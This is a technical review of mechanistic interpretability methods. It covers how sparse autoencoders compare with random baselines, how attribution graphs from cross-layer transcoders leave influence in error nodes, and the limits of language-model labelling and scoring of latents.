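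They compared four dictionary designs. TopK keeps the k largest entries for each activation, and BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a batch. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200), although they explained about 67% of the variance.

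In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs now had an explained variance of 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The division is certainly arbitrary here, because true features existed and the dictionaries reconstructed the data in other ways. TopK's near-perfect result with equally common features also shows that the problem could be solved. The test may still be harsher than real life because each activation combines a fifth as many directions as the space has dimensions, compared with about 7% (160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions) in the team's main dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. But it is easier in another respect, because the artificial features occur independently of one another, unlike real ones.

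### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations while keeping part of each SAE random. With a *frozen decoder*, the latents' directions stay fixed at random values, which the team drew so that their overall spread resembled that of real activations. With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. With a *frozen encoder*, random weights largely determine which inputs activate each latent, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

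If the standard tests measure how well an SAE has learned features, a fully trained dictionary should easily beat all three. The table gives the results for BatchTopK dictionaries on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well the single best latent for a concept, such as positive sentiment, picks out texts that have it. Guessing would score 0.50. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

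| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On interpretability, which is the accuracy with which a language model predicts from a label whether a latent is active, the best partly random dictionary scored 0.87 and the fully trained one 0.90. (These are average accuracies, so they cannot be put straight into the earlier calculation with pass rates of 87% and 90%.)

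No single random baseline does well on every test. The frozen decoder comes close to the trained dictionary on probing but falls well behind on editing. The usual summary, that random dictionaries match trained ones (0.87 against 0.90, 0.69 against 0.72 and 0.73 against 0.72), uses the best baseline for each test. Across two models and several layers and designs, the fully trained dictionary was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

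The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction it has learned, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 leaves room for a lot of learning. The encoder trained with it is also entirely free to learn, and it determines when a latent is active, which is what a label describes. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had labels that scored above 0.7.

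Still, having the right directions improved the test scores surprisingly little. When the team tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves much less room for learning, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. They suggest that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. They also found that during ordinary training, explained variance reached 0.80 within the first 5% of steps, close to its final 0.86, while most latents still pointed close to their random starting directions. If much of a dictionary's success comes before its directions have moved far, it is not surprising that the seed matters.

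Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training the three partly random versions alongside any proposed new design. Each dictionary took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU, so research agents could run this comparison routinely.

### Dictionaries for random networks

Researchers can also randomise the network instead of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so a repeated word produced a different input each time.

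In the largest model, label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. In the smallest model, the trained version scored clearly higher. The overlap is probably because text is full of simple patterns, and a random network preserves many of them. Latents from random networks tended to be active on only one or a few different tokens. Latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers of trained models, but not of random ones. A label such as "the word *file*" may be accurate for a latent from a random network, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned.

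Defenders of SAEs emphasized this difference in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter blamed the evaluation methods and bet that latents from random networks would look much worse on inspection. Another noted that all three of the paper's sample latents from random networks responded to single tokens, which makes them the easiest kind to label. Participants also pointed out that Anthropic had tried a random network in its first SAE paper in 2023 and found many single-token latents but few others that made sense.

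Gerasimov and colleagues later provided evidence for the defenders. They trained dictionaries with different seeds and found that a large share of latents were stable on the trained GPT-2. That share collapsed on a version with random weights, although labels there could still score highly. SAEs therefore do pick up something the network learned in training, and comparing seeds reveals it where label scores may not. But a latent that reappears in many runs may still be the wrong unit, because the same loss can lead every run to the same "blue square".

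### Designs that pass some of the tests

The older design, with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, is the most stable across seeds. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, 81% of its latents were stable and only 0.3% were unstable. But it explained less of the variance (0.83) than the most stable TopK dictionary (0.86), which had 62% stable latents. TopK recovers artificial features best, but on real activations its partly random versions again came close to the fully trained one. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but Chanin and colleagues found that they show more hedging because their inner dictionaries are so small.

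Archetypal SAEs tie their directions to examples in the data, and their designers reported much better agreement between runs. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes that agreement partly to the experimental setup. The archetypal runs shared their entire decoder initialisation, so they started with the same directions, and their similarity at the end could not show that training had brought them together. Paulo and Belrose warn of a similar problem with Google DeepMind's public dictionaries, which all started from one seed. Another team had found that latents in neighbouring layers matched well, probably in part because of the shared seed.

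The most promising fix is a pooled dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that were most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable latents, reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and had competitive benchmark scores. But Korznikov and colleagues showed that some of those benchmarks depend little on learning the right directions. Choosing the latents that reappear most often also does not remove absorbed or composite latents that most runs learn.

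## Circuit tracing and the part it leaves unexplained

A circuit made of latents can be no better than the latents. Researchers still build such circuits because they learn little from a latent's label until they know what activates the latent and how it affects the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's method for finding out both. The method extends a calculation that *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) introduced for ordinary transcoders.

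The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the latents active on one prompt influence one another and the model's next token. The graph also has nodes for what the dictionary does not reconstruct, so researchers can measure part of what the explanation leaves out.

### Building the graph

An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP block. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a latent reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer's MLP block and of every later one. If x_ℓ is the activation vector at layer ℓ, then the activities a_ℓ of that layer's latents and the imitated output ŷ_ℓ are

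a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ a_1 + W_2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

where the matrix W_k→ℓ converts the activities of layer k's latents into a contribution at layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

This design shortens circuits. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version replaced with latents at layer 1.

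The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLP blocks. Anthropic's largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, and the replacement model built with it matched the original's top prediction 50% of the time. The test left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. The mismatch is partly due to errors building up, since each layer receives input that earlier layers have distorted.

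A model whose output differs from the original's half the time is unreliable for studying it, so the team builds a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on the others, and the normalisation factors, which rescale the activations, at their values in the original model. Then they add an *error node* at every layer and token position to supply whatever the transcoder missed. If an MLP block adds 10 units along some direction and the latents account for 8, the error node adds the other 2.

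With error nodes included, the local model reproduces the original model's output exactly. Error nodes would produce the same match for any dictionary, including a random one, so the match is not evidence that the latents are right.

The transcoder has replaced the MLP's nonlinear step and the other nonlinear steps are frozen, so the direct effect of one latent on another is a simple product:

edge from s to t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

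A latent's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose an "Austin" latent receives 6 from "Texas", 3 from "capital" and 1 from an error node. Its total input is 10, and the tenth that comes from the error node is unexplained.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%.

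People then read what remains, label the latents and group similar ones into *supernodes*. When the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three latents respond to the word "digital". Only the word's first letter matters here, so the team groups them into one supernode. The team tried several ways to automate the grouping, but none covered all the groupings they needed.

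### Testing the graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which may work differently from the original model. The team therefore checks a graph by changing latents in the original model and seeing whether the effects match the graph.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and the graph shows one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When the team suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the approximate size but computed the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The two paths seem real, but the graph does not predict the exact effect of disrupting one.

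Across many pairs of latents, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier latent, which is good evidence that the edges are meaningful. But Ameisen and colleagues also compared the effects of making the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and they diverged further in subsequent layers. Larger dictionaries were, if anything, slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstruct activations better.

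The checks on individual graphs are also lenient. The team usually changed a whole supernode at once, chose the range of layers where the change had the most effect, and checked only whether other nodes rose or fell as expected.

### What the graph misses

Freezing attention hides the computation that determines which parts of the text the model attends to. For example, a model can complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" made the model more likely to output "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B beside the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The team found many cases where this limitation made their graphs "essentially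 useless". A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports that graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team had tried.

Graphs also leave out inactive latents, though a model's behaviour sometimes depends on a latent staying off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are suppressed when the model recognises a name. To find them, the researchers compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examined the latents active on at least one of the prompts.

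More troublingly, the transcoder may get the right results by a different method from the network's. Suppose a network has to decide whether a differs from b *and* c differs from d, where each is either 0 or 1. Its first layer makes the two comparisons and its next layer checks that both are true. A cross-layer transcoder can skip the intermediate step, so the resulting graph shows one step instead of two. Only four combinations of inputs make the answer "yes", so the transcoder can use one early latent for each and have those latents write the final answer directly.

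*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a small logical network whose true circuit is known. Training favors the shortcut because an active latent can write to extra layers with little added loss, while activating another latent in a later layer adds to the sparsity penalty. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows that transcoders can depart from the original mechanism even though they have to match its output at every layer. Error nodes don't reveal a shortcut that reproduces every output, because it leaves no error.

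### How much of the influence nobody can read

Two scores summarise how much of a graph runs through latents and how much through error nodes. To calculate them, a program takes the absolute value of each edge weight and rescales the weights so that those into each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights. Error nodes have no inputs, so every path traced back from the output ends either at a token in the prompt or at an error node.

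The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and reaches the output through latents alone. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. A node that gets only some of its input from error nodes therefore receives partial credit.

The replacement score is usually much lower than the completeness score because small gaps compound along a path. If every node in a chain gets 90% of its input from readable nodes, completeness is 0.90, but only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the influence traces back to the prompt after four steps, and 59% after five.

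*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a transcoder that activates a fixed number of latents per token and learns during training how to divide them among the layers. On 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, it scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness, the best of the four designs compared. The replacement score means that about 38% of the influence on the model's answer comes from nodes that nobody can interpret.

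The true gap is probably larger. Neither score penalizes a graph for leaving frozen attention unexplained, so the graph for the multiple-choice question could score well without showing how the model found the answer. Both scores also count every latent as readable, even if nobody has labelled it correctly. A dictionary with a "blue square" latent gets full credit for it even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

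Activating more latents can raise the replacement score too. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, the JumpReLU design had the worst reconstruction, with 32% of the variance unexplained, but the second-highest replacement score. They attribute that score to the design's larger number of active latents, 452 per token against 360 for their own design, which gave influence more paths through the graph.

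Pruning and grouping nodes reduce the readable share further. For one of Anthropic's acronym prompts, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 after the default pruning left 55 nodes, and 0.58 after stricter pruning left 27. The few boxes in a published diagram usually cover even less. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much they cover, because the diagrams omit nodes that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those for "this is a math problem".

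### What is in the residual

Researchers sometimes call the unreconstructed part *dark matter*. Joshua Engels and co-authors studied it in sparse autoencoders and found that a linear map from the original activations could predict only about half of the error. They suggest that the predictable half contains features the dictionary has not yet learned, and that much of the rest is error introduced by the autoencoder itself. If they are right, a larger dictionary would fix only part of the problem. Nobody has shown that the same split holds for cross-layer transcoders.

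Larger dictionaries shrink the residual slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that the unexplained variance is proportional to m^−0.16, where m is the number of latents per layer, so doubling the dictionary removes about 11% of it. Their largest dictionary had 32,768 latents per layer and left 27% of the variance unexplained. If the trend continued, halving that share would take a dictionary about 76 times as large, far beyond the range they tested.

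The gaps also vary by layer. When every layer had the same number of active latents, more than 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 remained unexplained, and the new design lowered this by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. In Anthropic's models, the more abstract latents tend to be in the middle layers, so the largest gaps may fall where an explanation would be most useful.

A larger dictionary leaves smaller error nodes, but it also gives people more fragments to group by hand. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them. They found none, and the latents were more specialised in larger dictionaries.

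Some circuits depend heavily on the residual. In a sentence that starts "The girls that the assistants hate", the next verb has to agree with "girls". One experiment on Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs, replaced the error nodes at the last word with their average values in all but the final two layers. The model then kept only about 13% of its preference for the correct verb form. Restoring a few dozen latents in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values brought this back to roughly 80%. The model therefore seems to need information from the error nodes to compute those later latents. Averaging the error nodes may also have given the later layers unfamiliar input and disrupted them more generally.

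Error nodes can also dominate an entire prompt. The Anthropic team gave the model a request, written in scrambled capitals, for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The team could see refusal latents at the end of the prompt but could not trace what had activated them.

### Mechanisms that researchers already knew

One way to judge circuit tracing is to apply it to behaviour that people can already explain. On addition, Anthropic's graphs broadly agree with earlier research on neurons, which found that models combine several rough rules about size and final digits. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since collaborated on replications and extensions, which Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe.

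*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, is a closer test. It used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 should complete with a number above 11. Research in 2023 had traced this ability to MLP neurons that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 latents, built a graph for this prompt, and measured how the most influential latents affected each possible answer for each possible starting year.

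The graph led to latents about large numbers and later dates without the laborious experiments behind the original discovery. But the resulting explanation was less clean than the one based on neurons. The latent with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 1711. A third, fairly influential latent promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Some descriptions based on sample texts also disagreed with these measurements.

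Goodfire selected its latents from one prompt, while the 2023 study combined many, so a fairer comparison might remove some of the clutter. Still, the transcoder replaced a few neurons that work across a wide range of years with many latents that look like special cases. If the neurons are the better units here, the transcoder has made a simple mechanism look complicated.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, using ordinary transcoders on five Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches the noun. In the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the graph showed latents for "accountant" that increased the probability of "an". Switching such latents off made the model less accurate on nouns that need "an". Multiplying their activity by five corrected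 many wrong answers, while doing the same to random latents did not help.

Hanna and Ameisen then considered a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" direction promotes "an" directly. They repeated the intervention with all other latents frozen, and most of the effect disappeared, as expected if the direction acts through the graph's intermediate "say *an*" latents. This result could have contradicted the graph, so the experiment is a stronger test than showing that the intervention changes the output.

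### Automating the graphs

By one estimate, an experienced person needs about two hours to read a single graph. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) automates the grouping and naming of latents. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model writes a few related prompts, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". A program records where each latent is most active across these prompts and uses fixed rules to assign it one of four roles. A latent that always peaks on "Texas" is named "Texas", and one that peaks just before "Austin" is named "Say (Austin)". Latents with the same role and name form a supernode.

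On this prompt, the program grouped 458 latents of Gemma-2-2B into eight supernodes, with a replacement score of 0.53. A published, hand-annotated graph for the same prompt had 21 latents in five supernodes and scored 0.30. The familiar route from Dallas through Texas to Austin thus accounted for less than a third of the end-to-end influence in the hand-annotated graph.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by suppressing the latents for one answer and amplifying those for another. With Dallas as the target, the automatic groups switched the model's answer to Austin for 40 of the other 49 states, and the human groups did so for 38. The table shows how often such swaps worked in four subject areas, compared with swaps using random latents or latents chosen only for their influence in the graph.

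| Subject | Automatic groups | Random latents | Most influential latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

For each swap, Birardi and Paulo kept the best of seven combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked, so the percentages are optimistic. Because the controls had a similar search, the gap between the columns is more informative than the percentages. The program clearly finds latents that matter, and the names it gives them predict their effects. But it starts from a finished dictionary, and in the colour example, steering worked equally well with either set of directions.

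Other software makes the graphs themselves easy to produce. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) combines transcoder training, automatic labelling and graph-building in one open library. Draye and colleagues trained a transcoder with more than a million latents for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on a single eight-GPU machine. They report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 on that model and GPT-2. Both models are much smaller than Qwen3-8B, so these scores do not mean that the problem of error nodes is nearly solved. When Draye and colleagues tried to train for a high replacement score directly, the results were unstable and noisy.

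Hanna and Ameisen computed a graph for every example in their datasets. They labelled some graphs by hand and wrote a program to find the planning latents in the rest. The program counted a latent as a planning latent if it promoted the planned word or if at least five of its ten most strongly activating texts contained that word. This method can find only mechanisms that researchers already know to look for.

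Even people mislabel latents. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled a "6 + 9" latent as "the sum ends in 5", because such sums came next in the sample texts. They noticed the mistake because they could check the latent against all 10,000 additions of numbers below 100. No such complete list of cases exists for a latent related to refusal or deception, so an automatic labeller could make the same mistake there with no easy way to discover it.

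Using a program to turn a labelled graph into sentences adds another risk, because error nodes have no labels and a summary written from the labels leaves them out. For the scrambled request, the summary might read, "The model recognises a harmful request and refuses." The refusal latents support "refuses", but the graph contains almost nothing about how the model recognised the request. An agent that compares a thousand such summaries can't see how much influence came from error nodes, so it can't distinguish a graph that explains 30% of the influence from one that explains 80%.

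This risk follows from how the tools work, and nobody seems to have measured how often it leads to false conclusions. The program can easily reduce it by attaching both scores to every summary, recalculated for the nodes the summary mentions, and listing the places where error nodes supply most of the input. An agent could then look for another way to study those places before treating the explanation as finished.

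## Language models that label features and grade the labels

Language models usually write the labels on an attribution graph and produce the scores that researchers use to decide which labels to trust. Studies from 2026 give reasons for caution about what a high score shows about either the label or the latent.

### From OpenAI's neurons to Delphi

The method began in May 2023 with OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 labels the neurons of GPT-2 and predicts their activity from the labels. OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

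OpenAI acknowledged that these labels describe only how a neuron's activity correlates with the input text. The label "active on full stops" would fit a neuron that signals that the next word needs a capital letter, but it would also fit one that counts sentences.

The research group EleutherAI extended the method to dictionary latents with an open library called Delphi, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe. The program runs a model on 10 million tokens of text and records when each latent is active. An explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, reads 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and writes a label. A scorer, often the same model, then tests the label on a mixture of passages. By their estimates, writing a million labels would cost $200, but scoring them with OpenAI's method would cost at least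 $36,000, so they devised cheaper tests. The scores in common use are:

- *Simulation*, OpenAI's method: the scorer predicts how active the latent is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activity.
- *Detection*: the scorer says whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage, and the score is the share of right answers.
- *Fuzzing*: the scorer sees a passage with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the label. The marks are in the right places in some passages and in the wrong places in others.

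Guessing gives about 0 on simulation and 0.5 on the other two.

One latent in Paulo and colleagues' tests responds to "buffer" and a range of related words. When the explainer saw only the passages with the strongest activity, its label described a buffer as something that separates or protects. When it saw passages from the whole range, it added cushions, zones, and words such as "buff" and "Buffy". The narrow label scored 0.74 on detection and the broad one 0.93. With 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, the scores could have come about like this (the breakdown is invented):

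narrow label: (50 + 98) / 200 = 0.74

broad label: (90 + 96) / 200 = 0.93

The first number in each bracket is how many activating passages the scorer accepted, and the second is how many non-activating passages it rejected.

Half of the passages in this test activate the latent, but most latents are active on less than 0.1% of ordinary text. Suppose this one is active in one passage in a thousand. Out of 100,000 passages, a scorer with the broad label would correctly accept 90 of the 100 that activate the latent and wrongly accept 4% of the other 99,900, or about 4,000. Only about 2% of the passages it accepted would activate the latent. Even with a false acceptance rate of 0.5%, which would usually produce no errors in a sample of 100, the scorer would wrongly accept five or six passages for every one it correctly accepted.

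The same label can also score well on one test and poorly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because the scorer could tell that a marked "is" fitted the label, but not which sentences would activate the latent. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because a simulator has to predict which part of the address activates the latent.

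### Where the process is circular

Scoring a label against real activations is an outside check on it, because the activations come from the network under study and neither the explainer nor the scorer can change them. If a latent labeled "ripe fruit" is active on fire engines, the scorer predicts wrongly and the score falls. When Paulo and colleagues gave latents random labels, the median score was 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing, compared with 0.74 and 0.76 for the real labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, are therefore only partly right to call automated interpretation "self-referential" on the grounds that language models both write the explanations and evaluate them.

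This check can miss a label's errors if the passages don't expose them. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 neurons whose OpenAI labels had scored at least 0.8. They generated sentences that fitted each label and collected others that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the sentences that fitted its label, and the label covered 50% of the sentences that activated the neuron. OpenAI had scored each label on five strongly activating passages and five random ones. If a neuron responds only to "2000", the label "the years 2000 and 2001" will usually get a perfect score, because five random passages are unlikely to mention 2001.

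Better passages would fix that problem, but they would not test whether the latent is the right unit. The process is circular because the dictionary's encoder determines when a latent is active, and the explainer and scorer only describe and predict that activity. None of these steps depends on what the network does with the latent's direction, so the score would be the same if later layers ignored it.

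Kim and colleagues give an example from a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-9B. One latent is active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another on "state". An expert who compared the passages that activated each one noticed that the "sta" latent seemed to cover every such word except "state", as in the absorption of "short". The labels were accurate, and scoring each latent separately would not have revealed the arbitrary boundary between them.

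An accurate label may not identify a specific latent. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. About 82% of the latents shared their label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Those 101 came from two models and many layers, so some of the repetition may be harmless. But a finding that a model "uses its plural-noun feature" could refer to any of dozens of latents, and a detection score would not show which.

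In a separate test, Huang and colleagues checked whether OpenAI's labels help find the neurons a network uses. In one example, GPT-2 reads "The year after 2023 is", but a neuron's activity is replaced with its activity on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. They made similar swaps on several tasks, using groups of neurons chosen by label score. On most tasks, swapping these groups had about as much effect as swapping random ones. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words had far more effect, so the network did use some neurons for these tasks, but the labels didn't help find them.

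A narrower problem is that the explainer and scorer may share biases. Because labels are scored against real activations, a shared bias cannot give a high score to a label that carries no information about the latent, but it can affect which of several labels scores best. For example, language models process tokens rather than letters, so both models may struggle with spelling, and a correct label about the last letter of a word might score no better than a vague one. Two similar models may also interpret vague wording in the same way. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" means all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. If both models interpret it as all Italian food, the label may score well and still mislead a person.

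### Scores without explanations

A scorer can do well for reasons unrelated to the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found such a shortcut in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts latents and their labels. The program that built the tests marked an average of 3.6 tokens in non-activating passages and 1.9 in activating ones. On 500 GPT-2 latents, a rule that used only the number of marked tokens had an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers.

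Chen had to supply this rule with the number of marks in the non-activating passages. A version that used only the marks in each test still scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models, but its result on a small Gemma sample was inconclusive.

The language models may not have relied on counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of passage had the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance, but Llama 3.1 70B scored almost exactly as before. Gemini 2.0 Flash, another scorer, may have relied partly on where the marks were. Chen concludes that the level of a score on these tests is weak evidence of the explanation's quality, but found no evidence that published rankings of latents or dictionaries are wrong.

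In OpenAI's original data, much of a simulation score can also come from recognising which passages activate a neuron, without knowing which words do. Each test set mixes strongly activating passages with random ones, and the published files list the five strongest first. On 400 neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activity. Predicting full activity throughout the first five passages and none elsewhere gave 0.227. GPT-4 could not have used this rule, because it did not see the passages in that order.

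Even without shortcuts, a single latent's score depends heavily on chance. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied one part of the process at a time on dictionaries for two models. They measured how consistently each latent scored with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

It is 1 if every latent keeps its score when the process changes, and about 0 if repeated scores for one latent are no more alike than scores for different latents. (Estimates can fall slightly below 0.) These are the results for the larger model, Apertus-8B:

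| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Source of the text | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Explainer model | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Drawing different passages from the same source changed the ranking of latents almost completely. On simulation and detection, the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random sets would. For simulation scores on the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the design of the dictionary for less than 7%. Average scores for a whole dictionary varied much less between draws.

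A low ICC could also mean that the latents differ little in quality. Either way, an automated system that keeps only the latents with the best scores from one draw is choosing largely at random. Averaging scores over more draws can fix this, because errors from separate draws are independent.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied explanations of whole classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a biography. A language model, the simulator, reads an explanation of the classifier and predicts its answers on new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of these texts, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. With no explanation and no examples, only the task and the names of the classes, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, a simulator has to predict at least 40% of the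 classifier's mistakes:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The simulators were apparently solving the task themselves and often making the same mistakes as the classifier, though some of these "mistakes" may be errors in the dataset's own answers. Explanations added little, except on harder tasks such as telling anger from annoyance. On one set of biographies, two different explanations both scored 0.712. One gave words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" as signs of a dentist, while the other gave words such as "professor" and "scholarship" as signs against a dentist.

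Replacing the class names with "Class 1" and "Class 2" prevented simulators from solving the task directly, but the best explanation then only revealed which class was which. A model that scores latent labels is less able to solve its task without the label, since a plain passage does not show which latent is being tested. But the experiment shows that a simulator can predict a model's behaviour well without learning anything from the explanation.

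### What people find when they check

Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in the SPAR research programme in autumn 2025, checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 latents of a Gemma-2-2B dictionary. They wanted each label to be complete, concise, clear about its limits, correct on edge cases and explicit about any effect on the output. Of the 50 labels, 19 (38%) failed to meet these standards. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the latent was about the next word, three were hard to read, and two were factually wrong. One of the two wrong labels was "short substrings", for a latent that responds to tokens ending in "u".

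Their criteria were strict, and the sample is too small for the 38% to be precise. They also had interpretability researchers write labels, using the website's tools to test prompts and steer the model. More surprisingly, these human labels averaged 58% on detection across 27 latents, compared with 85% for Delphi's. One human label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%, while Delphi's label for the same latent, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

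Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human labels were better but too complicated for the scorer to apply. They note that more than 98% of a latent's activity is weaker and messier than the passages that look cleanest, and that a label covering all of it needs qualifications. But Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automated labels and also did the scoring, so it may have favoured labels phrased like its own. The human labels may also have been less accurate than their authors believed. A scorer from another model family could help separate these explanations.

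They also built an agent that could invent test sentences, steer the model and revise its labels. It averaged 81% on detection, slightly below Delphi. On one latent it formed and tested several theories, then tried 45 rewordings of the label for a gain of about 2%. Labels about effects on the output did not raise its score, so it rarely used steering, even though many of Delphi's failures involved such effects. Better experiments may not help an agent much if it still works towards the old score.

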